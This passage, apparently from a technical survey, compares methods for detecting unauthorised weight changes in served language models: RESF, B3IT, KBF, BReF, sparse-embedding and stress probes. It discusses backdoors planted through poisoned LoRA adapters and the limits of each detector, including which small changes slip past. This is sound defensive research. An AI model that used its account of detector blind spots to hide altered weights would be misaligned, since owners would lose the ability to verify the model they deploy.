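where Var(ln p) is the variance of the log-probability across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. A large trace does not imply a large S(x), however. When two tokens tie exactly and no others are plausible, their log-probabilities are equal. The variance is then zero and so is S(x), even if the trace is large.

For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p and a gap g between their logits, S(x) is proportional to g·p(1 − p) if the gradient of the gap stays the same. This product is largest when the probabilities are about 82% and 18%. The entropy penalty pushes the search towards inputs where the model is even more certain of one token.

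### Turning a soft prompt into tokens

Gradient ascent changes its input by small amounts, which is impossible with tokens. RESF therefore begins with 20 random tokens and replaces them with their embeddings, forming a matrix of freely adjustable vectors called a soft prompt. An optimiser adjusts the soft prompt for 500 steps to raise J(x). The resulting vectors generally do not match the embeddings of any real tokens, so a user cannot type them.

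RESF then uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method used in work on adversarial prompts, to find real tokens. In its usual form, GCG calculates the gradient of the objective at each position and uses it to estimate the effect of putting each vocabulary token there. These estimates are rough because replacing a token is a large change, so GCG runs the model on a sample of the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Hu and colleagues run 200 such steps to find tokens that preserve the soft prompt's sensitivity, but they do not report how much of it the tokens preserve.

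A token sequence can also change when the client sends it as text, because the server's tokenizer may tokenize it differently, for example by joining "un" and "able" into one token. A checker should decode each finished probe, tokenize the text again and discard the probe if the tokens differ. The server may also add a system prompt or markers around the user's message, and the owner must include these when computing the reference.

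Because S(x) is itself a gradient, increasing it requires second derivatives, and the researchers could optimise only one probe at a time. Building 100 probes for a 7-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on two H20 GPUs, or nearly five minutes per probe. ESF takes about two minutes per probe on models of this size.

### Allowing for a different temperature

An honest server may run at a different temperature from the one at which the owner recorded the reference. RESF is designed not to treat this as a modification. The owner records the probabilities pᵢ of the possible first tokens at a temperature of 0.7 and keeps those above 1%. If the server uses a lower temperature, the probabilities become

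qᵢ(β) = pᵢ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β

where β is the recorded temperature divided by the server's. Suppose the recorded probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. At half the temperature, β is 2 and they become 78%, 20% and 2%. No value of β turns them into 60%, 10% and 30%, so that result would point to a modification.

The checker sends a probe up to 100 times and applies two checks to the answers as they accumulate. The support check looks for tokens that are not on the list. If the unlisted tokens have a combined probability p_out in the reference model, the check raises an alarm when one of them appears within the first

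N = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − p_out)

draws, rounded up, where α is the intended false-alarm rate. Hu and colleagues used 1%. If p_out is 0.1%, N is 11. If p_out is 5%, N rounds up to 1, and an intact model then fails the check 5% of the time, five times the intended rate. The check therefore needs probes with very little probability outside the list, which is what the entropy penalty favours.

The goodness-of-fit check starts at the 30th draw. After each draw, the program finds the β that best explains the counts so far and calculates how often each token should have appeared. It then computes Pearson's statistic:

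χ² = Σᵢ (nᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ

Here nᵢ is the observed count of token i and eᵢ is the expected count. A large value means that no temperature fits the answers well. The program tests the data up to 71 times, so it limits the false-alarm rate of each test to 5%/71 to keep the total within 5%. This check is weak if the list contains only two tokens, because a lower temperature can reproduce any shift towards the more likely one.

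### Results for ESF and RESF

Hu and colleagues tested nearly the same models as Bai and colleagues, with the same kinds of fine-tuning, backdoors and quantisation. The table gives the range of detection rates across the five models in each paper. The comparison is rough because the training settings may differ and one RESF probe can use 100 queries, whereas an ESF probe uses one.

| Modification | ESF, 1 probe | ESF, 5 probes | RESF, 1 probe | RESF, 5 probes |
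|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 72.0–100% | 100% | 75.3–87.7% | over 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 45.6–95.2% | 100% | 50.4–73.4% | over 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 56.2–80.0% | 99.8–100% | 32.0–64.1% | 97.8–99.99% |
| Backdoor, all weights | 76.4–100% | 100% | 75.8–89.4% | over 99.9% |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 47.6–95.8% | 99.6–100% | 58.6–73.8% | over 99.9% |
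| Backdoor, LoRA | 62.8–86.6% | 99.8–100% | 34.9–55.0% | 96.4–99.99% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 43.4–66.2% | 99.2–100% | 37.9–82.3% | 97.0–99.99% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 55.6–81.2% | 99.6–100% | 62.1–86.4% | over 99.9% |

A single RESF probe detected LoRA less often than a single ESF probe, even though it used more queries, but it raised fewer false alarms. With one probe, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.24% to 1.52% across the five models, and it reached only 2.12% when an intact model ran at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7. Lower temperatures make detection harder because unlisted tokens become rarer, but five probes still detected over 84% of the backdoors in Qwen 0.5B at a temperature of 0.1.

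One test measured how little training RESF can detect. After only ten steps of LoRA fine-tuning on poisoned data, one probe detected 37.65% of modifications to Qwen 0.5B and five probes detected 98.80%, the highest figure in the paper's abstract.

The five-probe results are hard to interpret. Five independent probes that each detect 37.65% would together detect about 91% if a single alarm were enough. Under that rule, the false-alarm rate for Qwen 0.5B should also rise, from 1.52% to about 7%, but Hu and colleagues report a fall to 0.54%. Combining the evidence from all five probes before deciding could improve both rates. But the paper describes the procedure for only one probe, so the single-probe results are a safer guide.

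Those results do show that optimising the prompts improves detection. With the same checks, a single unoptimised prompt detected between 14% and 24% of the backdoors in Qwen 0.5B, depending on how the researchers trained them. Prompts optimised only for low entropy detected 16% to 43%, and prompts optimised only for S(x) detected 29% to 64%. Prompts optimised for the full objective detected 42% to 89%. Optimising for three output tokens instead of one raised detection of the LoRA backdoor from 42% to 69%, but each extra token required another round of optimisation.

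RESF probes also look unnatural, with an average perplexity of about 5,700. Hu and colleagues reduced this to 32 by splitting each probe into four pieces and spacing them through 100 tokens of ordinary text. They state that the probes remain robust in this form but report no detection rate for it.

### An error in RESF's false-alarm bound

Hu and colleagues support the entropy penalty with a mathematical result, Proposition 5.1. It states that an intact model returns a token other than its likeliest one with probability at most H/ln|V|. A simple example disproves this. Take a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in which one token has a probability of 0.9, another has 0.1 and the rest have zero. The entropy is

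−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats

Since ln 32,000 is 10.37, the proposition gives a limit of 0.03. The true chance is 0.10.

For a given entropy, the most likely token has its highest probability when the other tokens share the remaining probability evenly, because an even split produces the most entropy from a given remainder. The proof wrongly treats this as the case where the most likely token has its lowest probability. At an entropy of 0.325 nats, the other tokens have only about 2% of the probability in total if they share it evenly, but 10% if one token has all of it.

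A valid bound follows directly from the definition of entropy. Let p* be the probability of the likeliest token. No token has a higher probability, so −ln p(y) is at least −ln p* for every token y. H is the average of −ln p(y), so it is also at least −ln p*. Rearranging gives

1 − p* ≤ 1 − exp(−H)

In the example, this limit is 0.28. For two tokens at 50% each, the limit equals the true chance, 0.5, whereas the proposition gives 0.07.

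Lower entropy still guarantees a more predictable answer, so the reason for the penalty remains valid. The experiments do not depend on the flawed bound, because the support check uses the recorded value of p_out and the researchers measured false alarms directly.

They next claim, in Proposition 5.2, that every modification within a certain size range makes the likeliest token less likely by a guaranteed amount. The proof works only for a weight change that points directly against the gradient of that token's probability. A change at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect, and a change along the gradient makes the token more likely.

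### B3IT: border inputs found by sampling

B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), by Chauvin and colleagues, uses border inputs, which are prompts whose most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities. The method requires an API that accepts a temperature at or near zero and returns the first token of the answer.

Random short prompts are enough to find near-ties without seeing any logits. The program sends each single-token prompt three times at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Three draws reveal an even two-way tie 75% of the time. A fourth draw would raise this to 87.5% but add a query for every prompt without a tie. If 1% of prompts are ties, the search takes about 400 queries per border input with three draws and 456 with four.

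For each of nine open models tested, between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 prompts were border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues also searched 131 commercial endpoints, serving 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 95 endpoints (73%) with 1,000 prompts and on 99 (76%) with 2,000. Adding models that produce visible reasoning before the answer raised the total to 102. Two endpoints hid the reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token.

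At temperature zero, the search relies on small variations in the server's arithmetic. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) mentions batching as one cause, since the number of queries a server processes together varies with its load. If the server did exactly the same arithmetic every time, it would always return the same token, and the search would find nothing.

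A checker could then try a temperature slightly above zero, where the server picks randomly between tied tokens. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the number of queries needed to find a border input approaches a limit as the temperature falls, then jumps to a different value at exactly zero. The researchers suspect that providers handle zero differently but have not confirmed it.

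After the search, the program draws 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference. Each later check draws three answers to each of five prompts, or 15 output tokens in total. Chauvin and colleagues analyse a simple rule that raises an alarm if any token appears in only one of the two samples. With three draws per prompt, this rule would often raise false alarms. An intact model that is evenly tied between two tokens returns the same token three times in a row with probability 1/4, and with five prompts this happens on at least one of them in 76% of checks.

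The experiments instead used the total variation distance, averaged over the five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. If the reference is an even tie between two tokens, three draws give a distance of 1/6 when both tokens appear and 1/2 when only one does. An intact model with five such ties has a 1 in 1,024 chance of averaging 1/2 on a check, whereas a modified model that always returns the same token for a given prompt averages at least 1/2 every time.

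Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on variants from their TinyChange benchmark. They measured performance by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a modified model gets a higher score than an unmodified one. Guessing gives 0.5. B3IT reached 0.9, at an estimated cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method with text-only access, a general comparison of output distributions, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 for $67 a year. B3IT still reached 0.87 on models changed by a single step of fine-tuning.

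These results do not show whether B3IT is better than ESF or RESF, because Chauvin and colleagues did not test the other two. Also, an AUC of 0.9 is not a detection rate of 90%, and the TinyChange variants include much smaller modifications. If a service returns log-probabilities, tracking them is cheaper still, at $0.14 a year for hourly checks of GPT-4.1, according to Chauvin.

In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Only one had direct public confirmation, an announcement by Together AI that it was redirecting requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. The live trial is therefore weak evidence about small weight changes, and the benchmark is better.

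### Why border inputs need renewal

After a weight change breaks a tie, the modified model returns the same token every time, so the prompt rarely reveals a further small change. The checker must then search for new border inputs and record a new reference. An approved update, new hardware or new serving software can also break the ties, so the checker may need to renew the probes even when nobody has made an unauthorised change.

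Border inputs found on one model are a poor starting point for finding them on another. Chauvin and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints and found that, when the two served different models, a prompt's odds of being a border input on one were only 1.07 times as high if it was a border input on the other. When different providers served the same model, the ratio was 2.40. This is still modest, so an owner who finds border inputs on a private copy should confirm that they also work on the deployed service. If the owner does this only after the deployed model has been modified, the reference will include the altered model.

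ESF and RESF also need new reference lists after an approved update, because the old lists describe the old weights. The owner can compute the new lists from the new weights without relying on the service.

### When to prefer low entropy and when to prefer a tie

RESF avoids uncertain answers, while B3IT uses prompts for which the model's top answers are equally likely. The choice between them depends mainly on how much control the checker has over the temperature and how large a modification they need to detect.

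A single answer to a low-entropy prompt can be strong evidence of a modification if it contains a token that the reference model almost never produces. However, the modification has to change the logits a lot to make such a token likely. If an unlisted token has a probability of 0.1% at a temperature of 1, its logit must rise by 6.9 relative to the others for it to appear in half of the answers. RESF's detection rates suggest that optimised prompts can produce large shifts even after modest fine-tuning, but smaller shifts will often go unnoticed.

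A single answer to a border input can't show whether the model has changed, because the intact model can give either token. At very low temperature, however, a few repeated answers can expose a very small shift. This advantage disappears if the service fixes the temperature at 0.7. Detecting a shift of 0.05 in the gap between two tied tokens would then take about 7,000 answers, by the rule ln(100)/D.

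Border inputs are the better choice for a customer who does not have the weights but can set the temperature to zero, and who wants to detect small changes after a known starting date. Low-entropy probes suit an owner who has the weights but cannot control the server's temperature, and who needs to compare the service with the original model from the first query.

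## Building sparse-embedding probes and stress probes

ESF, RESF and B3IT find their tokens by optimisation or by trial. A checker can also design probes by hand for a particular purpose. A sparse-embedding probe consists of input vectors in which only a few numbers carry a signal, so it exercises a small, known part of the weights. A stress probe is text that is unusual or difficult for the model, such as a rare token, a long repetition or a question at the edge of its knowledge.

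No published study appears to compare these probes with token probes on the same modified models. TinyChange, a benchmark by Chauvin and colleagues, would suit such a comparison because its modifications grow in strength by factors of two. They include 1 to 512 steps of ordinary or LoRA fine-tuning on real conversations, pruning of 0.1% to 100% of the weights, and Gaussian noise. The benchmark has no single-layer edits, so a tester would have to add them. The division into three families is a practical one, based on what the checker has to build and what the interface has to accept. The families overlap, since a rare token can also be a border input.

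### How to build a sparse-embedding probe

A server that accepts embeddings takes a matrix with one row for each position and one column for each of the model's d hidden dimensions. Nearly all the entries in an ordinary word's row are nonzero. To build a sparse-embedding probe, the checker starts from a baseline, picks a few positions and coordinates, and gives those entries a chosen size a.

Zero is the simplest baseline, but at least one entry must be nonzero. In a Llama-style model, whose layers have no bias terms, an all-zero input stays zero through every layer, so every logit is zero and every token is equally likely, whatever the weights are. The checker can instead start from a neutral baseline, such as the embeddings of "Answer with one word", add the signal to a few coordinates, and compare the responses with and without the signal. This keeps the model closer to normal operation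 but isolates individual weights less cleanly.

A sparse embedding isolates individual columns of a weight matrix W because the product Wx is the sum of W's columns, each multiplied by the matching coordinate of the input vector x. A word embedding mixes all d columns, so changes to different columns can partly cancel. If only coordinate i is nonzero, the first layer's query, key and value matrices each contribute only their column i. A LoRA adapter adds BAx to the product, and for this input BAx is B times column i of A, multiplied by the value of coordinate i.

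The choice of positions can isolate other parts of the first layer. Suppose only the first row is active, all later rows are zero, and the checker reads the response after the last row. The first position can attend only to itself, because a language model's attention excludes later positions. The zero rows produce zero queries, so they attend equally to every position up to their own. The first layer's query and key matrices therefore have no effect on the response until a second row is active. If the deployed model matches the reference with one active row but not with two, those matrices are the first to check.

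This isolation lasts for only one step because the first attention block returns a vector with nearly all coordinates nonzero. The later blocks therefore receive a mixture again, and the response also depends on their weights.

### What normalisation does to the signal

Before each block, most current models rescale the vector with a normalisation step called RMSNorm:

yᵢ = gᵢxᵢ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

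Here gᵢ is a learned multiplier for coordinate i and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, that prevents division by zero. If k of the d coordinates have size a and the rest are zero, mean(x²) is ka²/d. After normalisation, each nonzero coordinate has size gᵢ√(d/k), which doesn't depend on a. The table gives √(d/k) for d = 4,096.

| Active coordinates per probe | Size of each after normalisation | Probes needed to cover all 4,096 |
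|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| 256 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 256 |
| 1 | 64 | 4,096 |

If someone changes one column of a first-layer matrix W, the product Wx shifts 64 times as far for a one-coordinate probe on that column as for a dense probe. It does not shift at all for a one-coordinate probe on any other column. Gaussian noise changes all columns by similar amounts, so a sparse probe has no such advantage in detecting it.

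The cancellation fails if a is very small. With one active coordinate of 0.02 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the normalised value is about 6 instead of 64. Some older models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so the zeros become about −0.016 each after normalisation and the input is no longer strictly sparse.

A larger a still affects the later layers, because each block adds its output to the vector it received, and the size of that output hardly depends on a. When a is large, the vector at the active position therefore keeps nearly the same direction throughout the model, and each layer's query, key and value matrices act on it mostly through column i. But the last normalisation divides by the large signal, so making a ten times larger makes a change in a block's output about a tenth as visible at the active position. Reading the response at a later zero row avoids this loss,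 since that row does not contain the signal. The owner can try several values of a on a private copy with simulated modifications and keep the one that separates the copies best.

### Which servers accept embeddings

vLLM and NVIDIA's Dynamo accept embeddings, but public services rarely enable the option. Besides the risk of a crash, a filter that reads text has no text to inspect, and a caller would need to know the width of a closed model's hidden vectors. Sparse-embedding probes therefore suit an owner who controls the serving settings on rented hardware but doubts that the weights are still the right ones.

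An owner with this access can also send an ordinary prompt twice, once as text and once as the reference model's embeddings for that text. If only the text version produces a response that differs from the reference, the change is probably in the tokenizer, the prompt template or the embedding table. The owner could also send RESF's soft prompts directly, without searching for tokens to replace them.

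### Dense random inputs and Gaussian probing

Published evidence for vector inputs comes from image generators. *Evaluation without Generation* uses Gaussian probing to check whether LoRA adapters on model-sharing sites specialise in sexual content, including child abuse material, which investigators cannot lawfully generate. The adapters are for diffusion models, which make an image by removing random noise in steps. The method feeds the adapted model many noise inputs, records the hidden states of selected layers at each step, and averages them. A classifier trained on labelled adapters then sorts the averages into categories.

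For a small weight change Δ, the hidden state for a noise input ν moves by about J(ν)Δ, where J(ν) is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the weights. The researchers argue that measuring this movement emphasises changes that affect the computation, whereas a classifier that reads the adapter file treats all weight changes as equally important.

The researchers trained 1,000 adapters on harmless images and 1,000 on pornography, and used 1,024 noise inputs per adapter. When the test adapters came from unfamiliar image collections, a classifier that read the adapter weights did better on two of the three image models, and Gaussian probing did better on the third. Gaussian probing had a clearer advantage on adapters downloaded from the sharing site CivitAI. After the researchers rescaled each layer's update to the same overall size, the weight classifier's AUC fell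 from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. Gaussian probing also recognised all 126 adapters specialised for child abuse material across the three models. The researchers present this as evidence that the classes are separable in their data, but do not take it to mean that detection would be near-perfect in use.

They describe the rescaling as preserving what the adapter does. However, multiplying BA by a constant strengthens or weakens the adapter, which changes the model's output. The test shows that Gaussian probing can recognise the type of content despite such a change, but an integrity check should report the change.

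Parts of Gaussian probing may not carry over to text. Noise is a diffusion model's normal input, but random vectors do not resemble any word embedding. The method also reads hidden states, which a remote checker can rarely access, and its classifier needs labelled examples of each kind of adapter. An integrity check is simpler in one respect, because the owner can run the same noise through the reference model. The owner should then compare the responses one by one, since shifts in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

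### Rare tokens and near-empty prompts

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly ever appeared in training. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2025) find them from the output matrix, which has one row per token. They start with tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and remove a component that all rows share. They then average the unused tokens' rows and select the 2% of the vocabulary whose rows are closest in direction to that average. Training has shaped the model's response to such tokens very little, so a small weight change might easily alter it.

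The *UTF* experiments suggest that rare-token probes may miss some fine-tuning. *UTF* trained Llama 2 7B Chat to answer a string of 11 to 15 under-trained tokens with five others. The model still gave the same answer after fine-tuning on four ordinary datasets. *UTF* explains that such tokens seldom occur in fine-tuning data, so later training leaves the association intact. An adapter trained on ordinary text could likewise leave the responses to rare tokens almost unchanged. This evidence is indirect, because *UTF* trained the answer for 30 epochs, and a response that nobody trained may be less stable. A checker should include rare tokens in a probe set but not rely on them to expose fine-tuning.

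A near-empty prompt, such as a single space, gives the model almost no context, so the response shows what it favours by default. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) recommends this check for models with altered vocabularies. An intact model should favour common words or generic sentence openings. A rare token or specific name needs investigation if it dominates and stays near the top for unrelated prompts and at several temperatures. A customer can look for this sign without a reference, although a subtle modification would not produce such an obvious one. A new system prompt can also change the response while the weights stay the same.

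### Repetition, typing errors and conflicting instructions

To build a repetition probe, the checker repeats a word or short phrase a few hundred times, asks the model to continue, and records how many more repetitions it produces before stopping or changing course. Suppose that the reference model has a 1% chance of stopping after each repetition, which gives 100 repetitions on average, and that a modification raises the chance to 2%. A single-token answer provides 0.003 nats of evidence, while a whole run provides about 0.31 nats. By the rule ln(100)/D, about 15 runs would be enough, compared with about 1,500 single-token queries. The repetition probe therefore reduces the number of queries, but the number of output tokens stays about the same. This calculation assumes a constant chance of stopping, which a real model may not have.

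Typing errors disturb a familiar prompt, and their effect on the final hidden state depends on their position. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters in 100 prompts with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and tested three models with up to about 8 billion parameters. At the mistyped token, the hidden state rotated by 43° to 56° on average, while its length barely changed. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the rotation remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the final hidden state by only 4.7°. Replacing the closing question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4°, close to the 34.6° between unrelated prompts.

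A checker who wants a typo to influence the next token should therefore put it at or near the end of the input. These angles measure how the hidden state reacts to the input, not to a change in the weights. The original and modified models could react to the same typo in the same way, so the checker still has to test the probe on modified copies.

Conflicting instructions can bring two answers close to a tie. For example, a prompt can tell the model to answer only "yes" and then to answer only "no". Each instruction raises the logit of a different token. An owner with the reference weights can adjust the order and wording of the instructions until the two answers are almost equally likely, which makes the prompt a border input. Instruction tuning affects how the model resolves such conflicts, so an adapter trained on instructions may change its answers to these prompts. There appears to be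 no published detection rate for conflict or repetition probes used in this way.

### KBF: questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Much better evidence supports using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, though for a different purpose. *KBF* (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting; Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect a reseller that advertises one model and serves a cheaper one. The questions ask about obscure facts for which a model consistently gives the same answer, right or wrong, and other models give different ones.

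The program prompts the reference model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers in 15 fields, then turns them into short questions. One example is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which GPT-5.4 gives 126 °C. The program repeats each question with different settings, including a temperature of 0.7, and keeps it only if the answers agree. For boiling points, answers within 3 °C count as equal. The program can also drop questions to which a small model gives the same answer.

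Fang and colleagues tested questions at three levels of difficulty on four models. On common facts, other models matched the reference model's answers 78% to 96% of the time, so these questions did little to tell the models apart. On boundary questions, the reference matched its own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, and other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. On still harder questions, the reference matched its own recorded answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

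Before an audit, the program asks the reference all the questions again and counts how many answers have changed. From this count it computes p₀, a 99% upper confidence limit on the reference's mismatch rate. It raises an alarm if a model with mismatch rate p₀ would have less than a 5% chance of producing at least as many mismatches as the suspect. For Claude Opus 4.6, with 681 questions and a mismatch rate of 4.3%, p₀ is between 6% and 7%, and the suspect's answers must differ on about 8% of the questions to trigger an alarm. A modification that changes only one answer in a hundred will normally go undetected.

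KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which a model from the same or a lower price tier replaced the original, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. A later round of 28 checks with newer models also produced no false alarms. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the preparation of the questions.

However, KBF did not detect small weight changes when Fang and colleagues checked nine services that ran GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek V3.2 at 8-bit or 4-bit precision. It flagged none of them, which was the desired result for a reseller audit. The researchers then applied McNemar's test, which compares the answers question by question, and four of the nine services differed from their references at the 5% level. Only two of the four remain significant after a strict correction for nine tests, and the services may have differed in software as well as precision. KBF's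 decision rule therefore seems to discard some of the information that the answers contain about small weight changes.

KBF also favours questions whose answers stay constant, which makes them less useful for an integrity check. RESF's prompts had a similar weakness when they were optimised only for low entropy. An owner could adapt KBF by generating many boundary questions, testing them on modified copies of the model, and keeping those whose answers change.

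The researchers also rechecked services against their original answers, which is closer to detecting unauthorised weight changes. After 179 days, 10 of 11 services still matched, but GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An earlier check had found a smaller rise, from 1.7% to 7.8%, for a large Qwen model, and the researchers reproduced it on the official API. They do not know whether the providers had changed the weights or something else.

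### BReF: reactions to small changes in wording

Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, introduce BReF, a method that measures how a model's answer probabilities move when the question changes slightly. It uses 971 questions with four options, A to D, and 13 fixed edits, such as adding a space, doubling line breaks or inserting "Please answer carefully". For each edit and option, the program calculates

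r = ln p(after the edit) − ln p(before the edit)

This gives 13 × 4 = 52 numbers per question. To compare two models, the program selects the 25 questions to which both react most strongly and joins each model's numbers for those questions into one vector. The similarity is (1 + cos φ)/2, where φ is the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way.

BReF was built to find a model's parent. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models made from known parents by instruction tuning, other fine-tuning or quantisation. For each one, BReF ranked the correct parent first among up to 19 candidates. The average similarity was 0.967 between a model and its parent, 0.787 between other models of the same family, and 0.532 between models of different families.

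An integrity check would miss a modification that gave a similarity of 0.967 if its threshold allowed that score. But 0.967 corresponds to an angle of about 21°, whereas an exact copy with no variation between runs would have an angle of zero. The researchers ran two Falcon models twice on their own hardware and got identical probabilities both times. Under such stable conditions, a threshold very close to 1 might detect many of the modifications that BReF normally tolerates. Quantised copies could still be difficult to detect, because the average does not show how close they came to 1.

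The similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, not their length, so a modification that doubled every reaction would leave it at 1. An integrity check should therefore also compare the numbers in the vectors. Building the full record takes 13,594 prompts per model and requires the probabilities of all four options, which most public APIs do not return.

### Noise and relevance to users

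Unusual inputs can make an unmodified model less consistent, which raises the noise floor. KBF's hardest questions are an example. If a modification lowers the match rate by four percentage points, detecting a fall from 42% to 38% takes about 2.3 times as many answers as detecting a fall from 88% to 84%, because answers vary more when the match rate is near one half. The harder questions are worth using only if the modification changes their answers more than it changes answers to easier questions.

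Noise also caused false alarms in KBF's own tests. Fang and colleagues ran 80 checks of genuine models under unusual system prompts and other settings. Two checks gave false alarms, both on GLM-4.7-Flash, which already disagreed with its own recorded answers 16.2% of the time. In a separate test on three models, adding 2,000 characters of padding or contradictory examples caused no false alarms, so a strange context does not always make the answers unstable.

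An uncertain answer matters less if the owner records how often each answer occurs instead of storing only one. Repeated queries then average out the random draws, which is why B3IT can use ties. They do not average out differences between servers that change the probabilities themselves. Repetition probes are especially sensitive to these differences because one changed token can alter everything after it. Sparse-embedding probes with very large values may also magnify rounding differences. The owner should run each candidate probe repeatedly on unmodified copies and discard it if the variation is as large as the effect of a modification.

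A change visible only on strange inputs may not matter to a customer who cares about the quality of ordinary answers. A difference after 300 repetitions of one word does not mean that the model has become worse at summarising contracts, and the customer would need to test ordinary prompts to find out whether it has.

The objection is weaker for an owner who wants to know whether anyone has altered the weights. A backdoor is harmful because it stays inactive on normal inputs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* shows that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor into an adapter, and notes that users often merge downloaded adapters into a model after only a brief check. An odd response to even a rare token therefore gives this owner a reason to inspect the weight file.

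Stress probes can also look like ordinary requests. Fang and colleagues rewrote their boundary questions this way and sent them one at a time, without a fixed answer format. On five models, the rewritten questions still detected all ten substitutions tested and caused no false alarms. A provider would find such questions much harder to recognise as an audit than ESF's random-looking text.

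## Fine-tuning adapters and Gaussian noise

The shape of a weight change, as well as its size, affects whether a probe detects it. Gaussian noise changes the output by a similar amount for almost every input. An adapter that changes the weights by the same amount affects the output much more for some inputs than for others, and its training data largely determine which ones.

### Why changes of equal size look different

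The usual measure of a weight change's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Adding a change Δ with a Frobenius norm of 1 to a 4096 by 4096 matrix moves the matrix's output for an input vector x of length 1 by Δx.

Any such change is a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. An input that points exactly along a piece's input direction moves the output by that piece's singular value. The rank is the number of pieces, and the squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, which is 1 in this example.

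A rank-1 change therefore has one nonzero singular value, equal to 1. If a rank-16 change has equal nonzero singular values, each is 1/4, because 16 × (1/4)² = 1. Gaussian noise of the same size has entries with a standard deviation of 1/4096 and spreads its strength across 4,096 singular values. The largest is about (√4096 + √4096)/4096, or 1/32, by a standard result about random matrices.

For a random input, the average of ‖Δx‖² is ‖Δ‖²/4096 whatever the rank, so the output typically moves by 1/64.

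| Change with Frobenius norm 1 | Movement for a random input | Movement for the best-aligned input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | about 1/64 | about 1/32 | 2 |
| Rank 16, equal singular values | about 1/64 | 1/4 | 16 |
| Rank 1 | about 1/64 | 1 | 64 |

The KL divergence grows with the square of the movement. If the rest of the model responds to all these movements in the same way, replacing a random input with the best-aligned one cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of 4 for noise, 256 for the rank-16 change and 4,096 for a rank-1 change, which some knowledge edits make. A checker will not get the full benefit, because the prompt only indirectly controls x, a hidden vector inside the model.

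Random inputs also detect low-rank changes less reliably than they detect Gaussian noise in the weights. The noise almost always moves the output by an amount within a few per cent of 1/64. A rank-1 change moves it by less than a tenth of that amount for about 8% of random inputs.

### Why an adapter favours inputs like its training data

Suppose that a training step uses one input x₁, and let δ be the gradient of the training error with respect to the matrix's output. Plain gradient descent with step size η changes the matrix by −ηδx₁ᵀ. For a later input x, the output then moves by

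−ηδ(x₁ · x)

The output for x moves in proportion to the dot product of x and x₁, so it moves a lot if x resembles x₁ and not at all if the two are at right angles. These changes add up over many steps, so the output moves most for inputs like those in the training data.

LoRA follows this rule only roughly, because training adjusts A and B instead of the matrix itself. In the original recipe, A starts with random numbers and B with zeros. The first step then changes the output for an input x in proportion to (Ax₁) · (Ax), which compares the two inputs through only r numbers. At rank 16, the output for an input at right angles to x₁ typically changes about a quarter as much as the output for x₁, whereas under the exact rule it would not change at all. An adapter can therefore affect prompts unrelated to its training data, though less strongly.

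With a single probe, ESF and RESF generally detected LoRA less often than fine-tuning of all the weights, which fits this account, but neither team matched the sizes of the changes. Looking for inputs aligned with the change does little to help detect Gaussian noise, though inputs that produce near-ties are still useful.

### The Geometric Canary: noise and quantisation

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, measured how far changes of different sizes move a model's hidden states. The experiment covered 16 language models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Raju used 200 prompts written by other language models: 50 factual statements, 50 descriptions of scenes, 50 requests for explanations and 50 conversational remarks. For each prompt, Raju averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens and scaled the average to length 1.

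Three measures compare the original model's vectors with the modified model's. Each is zero when nothing has changed.

Shesha ranks every pair of prompts in each model by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the prompts' vectors. It then subtracts the correlation between the two models' rankings from 1. CKA (centred kernel alignment) also compares the relations between prompts, but gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. Procrustes rotates one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch.

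The table gives the mean drift for noise and quantisation.

| Modification | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Noise, σ = 0.02 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| Noise, σ = 0.10 | 11.9% | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Noise, σ = 0.20 | 36.1% | 23.8% | 27.8% |
| Noise, σ = 0.30 | 63.0% | 38.0% | 36.2% |
| Noise, σ = 0.50 | 71.6% | 43.0% | 41.4% |
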